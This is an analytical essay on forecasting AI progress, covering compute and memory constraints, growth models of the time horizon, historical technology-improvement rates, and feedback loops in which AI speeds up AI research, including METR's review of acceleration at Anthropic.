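The shortage in 2026 is in memory. According to Moody's, suppliers have already sold nearly all the AI memory they will make in 2027 and 2028. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for conventional memory rose about 90% in one quarter, and that new factories will make little difference before 2027–2028. Matsuoka also reports that managers at SK hynix, a leading producer, have warned of shortages until 2030. Memory now makes up 40–50% of an AI chip's component cost.

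When memory is expensive, the same growth in spending adds less compute. Since 2023, a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year. At that rate, 77% more spending would buy 2.6 times as much new compute, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI observes in chip sales. Matsuoka expects the cost of computation to fall by 25% a year from now on, or 10% if the shortage lasts, so a dollar would buy 33% or 11% more each year. If spending grew by 60%, TrendForce's figure, new compute would grow 1.8- to 2.1-fold in 2027.

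Part of the planned spending reflects higher prices. Gartner, a research firm, expects AI infrastructure spending to rise 53% in 2027, to $2.4 trillion, and Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* attributes some of the increase in server spending to higher memory prices. A modeller who converts forecast spending into compute using the price trend of the past three years will overestimate how much compute the money will buy.

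### Longer runs and more data

Training runs would reach the best length calculated earlier, just under nine months, around May 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* allows runs of up to a year, which moves the date to around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. Its figures show growth in training compute then falling from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Competition could bring the slowdown forward, because few developers want to spend a year on one model while rivals release three.

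Data may become scarce at about the same time. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training text should grow roughly as the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute until 2030 would require about 25 times as much text as today. Epoch AI assumes the 10-gigawatt run would use 2,000 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model Epoch AI knew of with published training details, was trained on just over 30 trillion.

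A comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts some trouble with text data even at 2026 levels of compute, and a lot of trouble by 2028–2030. But the commenter adds that researchers worked out how much text a model needs at a time when text was plentiful, so nobody had tried very hard to use less.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* rejects the idea of a "data wall", arguing that recent gains have mostly not come from more internet text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also use compute without new human writing. Data is probably the least certain of these limits. A data shortage might also lower the return on compute without slowing the growth of compute.

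### Energy efficiency in the long run

After investment levels off, further growth in compute depends on chips getting cheaper and more efficient. If performance per dollar improved 37% a year for thirty years, the total gain would be about 12,600-fold. At 49% a year, it would be about 157,000-fold.

The cost of electricity alone rules this out unless chips also use less energy per operation. Sharma estimates 10¹² operations per joule for 2026, after practical losses. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity buys 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-4's training run performed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar of total cost, so without better energy efficiency, operations per dollar could rise only about ninetyfold from there, even if chips were free. If operations per dollar grew 37% a year, the industry would reach that limit in the mid-2030s.

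Physical limits would allow computation to use far less energy than it does now. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, permits about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit operations per joule at room temperature. A single arithmetic operation involves many bit operations, so comparing this figure directly with current hardware's arithmetic operations per joule overstates the gap. Sharma estimates that the human brain is 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware. The brain's efficiency might be a more realistic target, though estimates of how much computation a brain does vary a hundredfold.

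Recent progress in efficiency is less encouraging. By Nvidia's peak figures, its Rubin chips do not clearly perform more operations per joule than the previous generation, Blackwell, because each chip draws much more power. Much of the earlier gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, and they can't shrink much below four bits. Sharma finds better efficiency for whole racks of Rubin chips because of their faster memory. Even so, it is a bold assumption that efficiency will keep improving at the recent pace for another thirty years.

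### Whether the trends can last until 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing on trend until 2030. It gives three main reasons these trends might not hold: investors could lose confidence or regulation could be strict, chips or power could run short, and developers could change how they build AI, for example by automating research. In November 2026 Epoch AI still said the trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

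Leaving aside deliberate pauses, several facts support this. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so many of the sites that will open in 2028 are already planned or under construction. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

Continued growth at the recent rate is harder to believe for training compute because individual runs would become so expensive. If the cost of a run started at $1.5 billion and kept growing 3.5-fold a year, as it has lately, it would reach about $225 billion in 2030. Matsuoka estimates $18–38 billion because he assumes that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold.

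The most likely outcome is somewhere between the two. Developers can keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving their largest runs a bigger share of their chips. After that, growth in training compute would have to slow towards the growth rate of the total chip stock, which is perhaps 2- to 2.5-fold a year, and then slow again when investment levels off.

### A model of what happens when compute slows

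Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. They argue that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Their model has two equations:

$$h = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}X^{\lambda}.$$

Here h is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithms and X is the compute researchers use for experiments. The parameter β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

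Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to X^λ/A^β. If X stops growing, A keeps rising and its growth rate falls towards zero. If X grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of X. When training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g_C, the time horizon therefore grows at

$$g_h = \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C = c\,g_C,$$

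where ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute. If growth in compute halves, growth in the horizon halves too.

This result requires ε to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant from the steady growth of both compute and the time horizon from 2019 to 2025. They also checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of model size and data.

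They then applied OpenAI's own 2025 spending forecast, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies, because longer tasks and higher reliability come later, so more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

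### How far to trust the proportionality

The test within model families leaves some doubt because the gains level off slightly among the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. The seven-year projection already looks wrong. Their trend without a slowdown reaches week-long tasks around 2028, so a seven-year delay would mean the mid-2030s, but GPT-6 Astra completed such tasks in September 2026, according to the press account that Faisal relays.

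The same account raises a problem for the main model. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four while training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, so c hasn't been constant. Compute for reinforcement learning may have grown much faster than the total, or reasoning models may have been a lucky discovery. Either way, a rule estimated from one period of steady growth is much less reliable when growth changes.

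The model also assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, not on researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added research staff to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They explicitly exclude AI systems that speed up research without extra compute, so the model will underestimate horizon growth if such systems appear.

It also leaves out the transition. When λ is 1, algorithmic progress adjusts to a change with a half-life of about five months if compute grows fivefold a year, but about two years if compute grows only 1.41-fold. The horizon would therefore keep growing faster than the rule predicts for several years after investment levelled off.

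### The growth rate after investment levels off

Take fivefold growth in compute with a seven-month doubling of the time horizon as the base. This makes c equal to 0.74. Suppose spending then grows at 3% a year, in line with the real economy, and chips improve 37% a year, an earlier Epoch AI figure that Tech Jacks Solutions relays. Compute grows 1.03 × 1.37 = 1.41-fold a year, and the doubling time becomes

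$$7 \text{ months} \times \frac{\ln 5}{\ln 1.41} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}.$$

Whitfill and colleagues give an elasticity of 0.454 and a λ/β of 0.95, which make c 0.89 and the doubling time 2.3 years. Their plot of OpenAI's history shows compute and the horizon growing at nearly the same rate, which would make c about 1. The recent four-month doubling gives a c of about 1.29.

| Yearly chip improvement, with spending growing 3% | c = 0.74 | c = 0.89 | c = 1 | c = 1.29 |
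|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (Matsuoka, lasting memory shortage) | 7.0 years | 5.8 years | 5.1 years | 4.0 years |
| 33% (Matsuoka, normal memory prices) | 3.0 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 37% (earlier Epoch AI figure) | 2.7 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 49% (Epoch AI, November 2026) | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Compute growth needed for a five-year doubling | 21% | 17% | 15% | 11% |

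In all but the last column, a five-year doubling of the time horizon falls between the first two rows. That rate requires spending to level off and chips to improve much more slowly than they do now. This is pessimistic for the 2030s but reasonable for the decades after, when chips may be reaching limits on energy efficiency. The physical requirements are also modest. With c at 0.74, thirty years at this rate would take about 280 times as much compute, and 2.4 times the spending, on chips about 115 times as cost-effective, would provide that.

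These doubling times are much longer than the nine months that the earlier scaling-law calculation gave for flat spending. That calculation assumed that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year regardless of compute, while here their progress slows when compute growth slows. Most of the disagreement about growth after the boom comes from this assumption. Staff numbers matter as well. If spending on compute and the number of researchers both grew only 3% a year and chips improved 37%, the version of the model that includes staff would give a doubling every 3.2 years instead of 2.3.

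The date when growth slows can matter as much as the slower rate itself. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months for four more years and then every five years. By late 2030 it would be about 67 times as long as in a model that uses a five-year doubling from today. If the four-month trend lasts until then, it would be about 2,400 times as long. All of these paths grow at the same rate afterwards, so a model that starts the slowdown too early stays too low by the same factor.

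## Checking a constant rate against the history of other technologies

AI has no record of growth after an investment boom, so a modeller who needs a rate for the 2030s and 2040s has to use evidence from other technologies, some of which have decades of data on cost or performance. Those data show fairly well how fast technologies improve, but less clearly whether the rate stays constant.

### How fast technologies usually improve

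Christopher Magee and colleagues at MIT measured the performance of 30 technologies over decades and found that each improved roughly exponentially, at its own constant rate k. A modeller can compare k directly with g, which is 0.139 for a five-year doubling.

Those 30 technologies account for less than 15% of US patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate k for nearly everything else. It sorts 5.1 million patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that do the same job with the same body of knowledge. The patents in a domain share one class in the US patent system and one in the international system. For example, the engine domain contains patents listed under combustion engines in both systems.

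They then calculated how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the paths that link earlier inventions to later ones. Earlier work by the same group had found a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of k. Singh and colleagues fitted

$$k \approx e^{6.22X - 4.97}$$

to the 30 measured technologies, where X is a domain's average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1. (They also apply a correction for converting back from logarithms, which raises k somewhat.) A domain of exactly average centrality, with X at 0.5, has an estimated rate of about 15% a year.

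Most domains are slower than that. More than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year and 83% by less than 25%, although a few very fast ones pull the mean up to 19%. A five-year doubling is therefore faster than most technologies. The published version of the study, which MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* describes, gives a range from 2% to 216% and also puts more than 80% of domains below 25%. These are some of the estimates from the earlier version:

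| Domain | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 9.8 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5.0 years |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Managing access to computer memory | 109% | 7.6 months |
| Network management software | 229% | 3.6 months |

The measures of AI progress span almost all of this range. A four-month doubling of the time horizon is a continuous rate of 208% a year, which would rank third among the 1,757 domains. Merali's figure for output per hour, about 8% a year, would be in the slower half.

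In one set of directly measured costs, no technology improved at close to 15% a year, the rate of a five-year doubling. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The 13 they dropped included nuclear power, which became more expensive. Only five of the 53 improved faster than 13.9% a year: DNA sequencing at 84%, hard drives at 58%, transistors at 50%, memory chips at 45% and laser diodes at 36%. The other 48 improved by 12% a year or less.

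That gap may only reflect which technologies are in the sample. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and their many chemical series come from a book published in 1972. Still, 15% looks more like a compromise between the rates for chemicals and computing than a typical rate for the technologies in this sample.

### Which technologies to compare AI with

The argument for comparing AI with all technologies is that nobody knows what AI progress will look like after the boom. A broad comparison also makes it harder to pick a flattering one. Heavy investment doesn't seem to guarantee speed either, since the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. (This is a weak test, because the centrality measure already adjusts partly for the size of a field.)

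But AI is software that runs on chips, and computing improves much faster than most other technologies. The 20 fastest-improving domains all involve software. Singh and colleagues find that 106 of 174 domains in computers and communications (61%) improve faster than 36.5% a year, their estimate for integrated circuits, compared with only about 6% of other domains.

The broad comparison also counts every domain once, so hammocks and candles get the same weight as semiconductors. The 50 largest domains hold 39% of the patents, and their median improvement rate is 23% a year, a doubling every three years. Thirty-five of those 50 are clearly improving faster than a five-year doubling rate.

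The very high rates for software deserve some suspicion. They are predicted from citation patterns, and Singh told MIT News that hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods, so there is little to check them against. The fastest domain also changed between the two versions of the study. In Farmer and Lafond's measured data, no rate exceeds 84%.

On balance, computing is the better comparison for training compute or the time horizon. A modeller who applies 15% annual growth to either has to explain why AI will stop behaving like other computing technologies, even if 15% is normal for technology in general. The broader comparison is more reasonable for output per hour, because its growth depends heavily on people and organisations.

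### What Moore's law took to sustain

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, is the best case for a constant rate. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, a factor of more than 30 million. Even here the rate depends on the measure. The cost of a transistor fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year over 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, while transistor counts grew at about 35%.

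Short stretches of a technology's history often look like S-curves. Singh and colleagues argue that these curves flatten for individual components or firms while the technology as a whole keeps improving. Optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips, once seemed to have levelled off but then went on improving. This gives some reason to doubt that AI progress will level off just because an S-curve fits a few years of data. But Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing accelerated over longer spans, so a constant rate may be a good approximation for only about fifty years.

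Keeping chip progress steady also took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They find that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that increase took place over about 45 years, each doubling needed roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. Growth was constant because the number of researchers rose about as fast as their productivity fell.

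Equitable Growth objects that the need for more researchers is hardly surprising, because the latest doubling adds millions of times as many transistors per chip as the first one did. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder" and a useful warning against treating exponential growth as the default. But the industry still had to find and pay those researchers, and a modeller who assumes constant growth assumes that somebody will keep doing so.

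A five-year doubling might require modest growth in the number of researchers. If each doubling took 14% more researchers than the last, as in chip design, their number would slightly more than double over the six doublings in thirty years. But nobody has shown that AI research gets harder at the same pace per doubling as chip design.

Some evidence suggests that effort matters less than this. Singh and colleagues report that earlier work by Magee's group found technologies kept improving exponentially even when the number of patents did not grow exponentially. For chips, the number of researchers is probably a better measure of effort than the number of patents, because firms can change how much they patent without changing how much research they do.

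### Frontiers that move in bursts

A smooth curve can hide very uneven progress. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) analyzes 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components, DigiKey and Mouser. Each capability in the data is one numerical specification of one type of component, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. For each year, the paper takes the 99th percentile of the products on record (or the 1st, where lower is better). The frontier is the best such value so far, and an advance is a rise in the frontier of more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%, since the previous year with enough data.

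M'Hamdi and Jeong hand-picked 29 capabilities and found 63 episodes of advance, meaning runs of consecutive years that each had an advance. Of these episodes, 49 (78%) lasted a single year. They also examined 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79% of the window's gain.

These figures are weaker evidence for bursts than they look. A window that has to start with a large gain will tend to have most of its growth at the start. A frontier defined as the best value so far also moves in steps whenever the yearly figures are noisy. A frontier that grew by exactly 15% every year would show no advances at all, because each yearly gain would be too small to count as one.

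M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge the first two problems and say that a proper test would compare their results with smooth progress and with rare random events. Their larger panel of 204 capabilities allows a rough comparison with random events. In that panel, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%, were advances. If advances came at random at that rate, 89% of episodes would last one year, compared with 78% in the smaller set. The two samples differ, but single-year episodes don't require any special mechanism.

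The advances were hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast them from four variables describing each frontier's history. Adding twenty more variables, on products, manufacturers and competition, made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. The gaps between advances were not reliably different from random ones once the test allowed for slow changes in pace.

For a long-run model, uneven progress matters mainly for timing. A constant rate can match average growth over twenty years even if it is wrong in nearly every individual year. AI progress slowed just before the first reasoning models, for example, when the Epoch Capabilities Index barely rose. A result that depends only on the level of capability in 2046 can still hold despite such lulls, but one that depends on the year capability crosses a threshold may not.

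### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond offer a way to keep a constant average rate while allowing for irregular progress. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats departures from it as temporary. They use a random walk with drift instead. Written for capability instead of cost, it is

$$\ln F_{t+1} = \ln F_t + g + n_t, \qquad n_t \sim N(0, K^2),$$

where g is the drift, n is a random shock and K is the volatility, the standard deviation of the shocks. After a bad year, growth resumes from the lower level and nothing makes up for the loss, so errors accumulate.

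If a forecaster estimates g from the past m yearly changes, the variance of the error after τ years is roughly

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from accumulated shocks. The second comes from a small error in the estimate of g, which adds the same error every year, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

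Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means pretending to stand at a past date and forecasting years whose outcome is already known. They estimated each drift from just five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts for the 53 technologies. Errors widened with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. Let θ be the strength of this tendency. The variance then becomes

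$$\frac{K^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right)\tau\left(1+\frac{\tau}{m}\right) - 2\theta\right].$$

Setting θ to 0.63 for every technology made the predicted errors match the actual ones closely. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit, so some agreement was inevitable, but it is impressive that one value worked at nearly all 20 horizons. The errors include those for several technologies whose trends changed during the period. There was some evidence that progress fell short of the forecasts at horizons beyond 11 years.

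Accounting for production doesn't improve forecasts much. Under Wright's law, the main alternative to a constant yearly rate, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), its forecasts mostly miss in the same direction as constant-rate forecasts, and by similar amounts. The two laws are equivalent while cumulative production grows exponentially, but if AI investment levelled off, Wright's law would predict slower progress. Singh and colleagues cite a study of military production in the Second World War in which growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs.

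### The range around 15% after twenty years

Volatility rises with speed. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond find that K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. For g = 0.139 this gives

$$K = 0.02 + 0.76 \times 0.139 \approx 0.126,$$

so growth in a typical year would be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. This value of K is an interpolation, since none of their technologies improves at a rate between 12% and 36%.

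After twenty years, the median forecast is 16 times today's capability. If the rate is known exactly and the shocks are independent, the standard deviation of ln F is 0.126 × √20, or 0.56. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that distance on either side, which is a factor of three, so it runs from 5.3 to 48. The other rows of the table add the sources of error that Farmer and Lafond found to matter:

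| Assumption | 95% interval after 20 years | Equivalent doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| Rate known, independent shocks | 5.3× to 48× | 8.3 to 3.6 years |
| Rate known, θ = 0.63 | 3.6× to 72× | 11 to 3.2 years |
| Rate estimated from 33 years of data, θ = 0.63 | 2.4× to 107× | 16 to 3.0 years |
| Rate estimated from 8 years of data, θ = 0.63 | 0.6× to 440× | No growth to 2.3 years |

Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data when they forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by 10% a year. They still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. AI's time-horizon record covers less than eight years, so the bottom row is closer to its situation. That row mainly shows that eight years of data are very little help in predicting the next twenty. It is approximate, because the formula is less accurate with so little data, and its lower end isn't realistic for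 a frontier, because developers can still build last year's model.

The 16-fold increase is also a median, and the average is higher because the distribution is skewed towards high values. With 33 years of data, average capability after twenty years would be about 25 times today's. The median path alone is therefore not enough to calculate expected benefits or costs.

Even the top of the widest interval corresponds to a doubling every 2.3 years, which is far slower than the recent growth of the time horizon. The intervals account for luck and for estimation error around a rate near 15%, but not for the possibility that 15% was the wrong rate for the chosen measure.

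Within those limits, the historical record supports a constant rate as a long-run average, with a wide range around it, for up to the twenty years that Farmer and Lafond tested. Extending the third row to thirty years, ten years longer than they tested, gives a median of 64 times today's capability and a range of 5 to 810 times.

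## Deciding whether the rate can be treated as exogenous

Historical rates of improvement depend on the money and effort that people put into a technology. A modeller who fixes the frontier growth rate assumes that nothing in the model affects that money or effort. This is reasonable for a model of a small country teaching its nurses to use AI, or of a start-up adapting an open-weight model, because neither has a noticeable effect on frontier developers. It is less reasonable for a model that covers the world economy, which pays for the chips, the leading firms, which do the research, or their governments, which can restrict both.

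The rate can be treated as exogenous if nothing that varies in the model would, in reality, feed back into frontier progress. A modeller can check this by listing the model's variables, such as wages, taxes, investment and the number of researchers, and asking how each would affect the leading developers. A modeller can often ignore small feedbacks. If leaving one out makes the growth rate wrong by Δg, capability after t years is wrong by a factor of e^(Δg·t). An error of 0.01 a year grows to 35% over thirty years, which is minor next to the other uncertainties, but an error of 0.05 grows to a factor of 4.5.

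An exogenous growth rate needn't be constant. If AI systems speed up research inside the leading firms, a follower faces a frontier that accelerates for reasons it can't influence. A model of the follower can still treat the frontier's path as exogenous, but a single growth rate would no longer describe it. Only a model of the leaders, their funders or their regulators would also need to make the rate endogenous.

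### Revenue that pays for compute

Better AI models bring in more revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better models. *GATE* follows this loop through the whole economy:

$$\text{investment} \to \text{effective compute} \to \text{automation} \to \text{output} \to \text{investment}.$$

Investment funds chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software, which determine the stock of effective compute. That stock is split between training and inference, and together these determine which tasks AI can automate and how much digital labour is available for each. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested.

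*GATE* calculates the growth rate of effective compute instead of assuming it. An imaginary social planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of present and future consumption. Limits on energy, the cost of expanding too quickly and the tasks that AI can't yet do all slow growth. Real investors differ from this planner because they can't capture all the benefits of their research and don't know what more compute will achieve. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems. It leaves out the supply of data and all productivity growth unrelated to AI, so it is more useful for tracing how the feedback works than for supplying a growth rate.

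In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) analyse the same loop, with "output" meaning either GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of log compute. Assuming compute grows in proportion to the money available, the loop can sustain accelerating growth on its own only if each ECI point raises output by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

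AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI has risen about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% per point, half of what the loop requires. Even 8% is too high, because it attributes all the growth to better models, including sales to people who had never tried AI before. The link is far weaker for the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.03% per ECI point at the current pace.

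So far, the revenue loop matters much more in a model of AI firms than in a model of GDP. It is also hard to observe, because AI labs fund most of their spending with investors' money instead of current revenue. Capabilities affect spending through investors' expectations, which can change much faster than sales.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The second loop runs through research. The usual starting point in economics is a research production function. The model of compute slowdowns by Whitfill and colleagues contains one, and with research effort of every kind, R, in place of experimental compute it becomes

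$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where A is again algorithmic efficiency, and λ and β have the same meaning as before. Growth fades if research effort stays the same, so a constant rate of progress normally needs effort that grows every year.

AI changes this because it adds to R. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, which raises research effort, which produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop as a product, which can be written as

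$$G = r\,u\,k.$$

Here r is the return to research (λ/β, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort), u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and k is the number of ECI points gained per unit of log algorithmic efficiency. If people and chips stop increasing, progress gradually stops when G is below 1 and accelerates when G is above 1, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Growth stays constant only if G is exactly 1, which there is no particular reason to expect.

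They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set k at 6.5, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equal gain in compute. G then exceeds 1 if u is above 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for G to exceed 1, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured u directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. They start in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% per point. This makes G about 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain acceleration.

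A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. One point of progress leads to another G points through faster research, those lead to G² more, and so on. If outside inputs keep growing steadily and G stays constant, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − G) times what it would be without the feedback. With a G of 0.56, progress is 2.3 times as fast but does not keep accelerating.

| Assumptions | u per ECI point | G | Eventual effect on the pace |
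|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain, r = 1 | 0.087 | 0.56 | 2.3× |
| Twofold productivity gain, r = 1 | 0.043 | 0.28 | 1.4× |
| Fourfold gain, but researchers provide a third of research effort | 0.029 | 0.19 | 1.2× |
| Fourfold gain, algorithms improving tenfold a year | 0.087 | 1.18 | Continuing acceleration |

The third row reflects Cunningham and colleagues' own point that labour is only one input to research. The fourth uses a more recent estimate of algorithmic progress, which they list but leave out of their main calculation, and it reverses their finding of no self-sustaining acceleration. Leaving it out is defensible, since research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. But the finding then depends on pairing estimates of growth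 in algorithmic progress and research effort, and neither rate is well known for 2026.

The effects of the loops also add together. Revenue supplies half the required strength and research supplies 0.56 of it, for a total slightly above 1, before counting the revenue that pays for experiments. Both figures are probably too high, and the revenue loop is slow because data centres take years to build. Still, in a model of the leading AI firms, it would be hard to defend a frontier growth rate that stays fixed regardless of what those firms earn.

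Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. If a training process has two steps that use equal resources and AI improves only one, total efficiency can at most double, even if that step no longer needs any resources. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A low-level program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can improve by at most a factor of two.

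### How much faster researchers work

The whole calculation depends on u, but most of the evidence for u is people's opinions about their own work. The best experiments show smaller effects than people report. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned for a second study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. The second study may understate the speedup because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing from it.

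Surveys give larger estimates. In METR's (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues from this in METR's *Notes* that coding agents more than double each researcher's productivity. But code is an input to research, and findings needn't increase in proportion to it.

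Surveys inside AI companies get more weight in public debate than they should. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and recommended surveys with bigger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if the report had been the only evidence. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence.

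### The dispute over compute

Even if AI made researchers far more productive, they might have too little compute to test their ideas. Suppose a lab's research labor, L, and experimental compute, X, both start at 1, and AI then raises L to 4 by making researchers four times as productive, while X stays the same. If labor and compute can replace each other, research effort might be their average, which rises 2.5-fold. If effort is √(LX), it doubles. If every idea needs its own experiment, effort is the smaller of L and X, so it doesn't rise.

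Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate which case is closest using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Experiments clearly matter, though. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

Capability growth may also depend on training compute, because much past algorithmic progress came from methods that help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the quality of algorithms and C is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches C. After that, capability stays at C² until somebody builds more compute, however many AI researchers are at work.

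But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that need scale because they expected to have it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work without it. This is plausible but untested, because compute has never stopped growing.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on the research loop comes from a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration AI had caused. It published the results on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, quotes the report at length ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself).

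METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff and worked closely with the two people it thought knew most about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive to share.

In the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering everything else, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

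According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, though this estimate was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. AI use therefore speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the formula above, that corresponds to a G of about 0.4, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 0.2 to 0.5. All of these values are below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The conversion is rough because it assumes that progress has already settled at its new pace. A sudden jump in research effort could also have doubled the pace temporarily, and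 diminishing returns would then slow it again.

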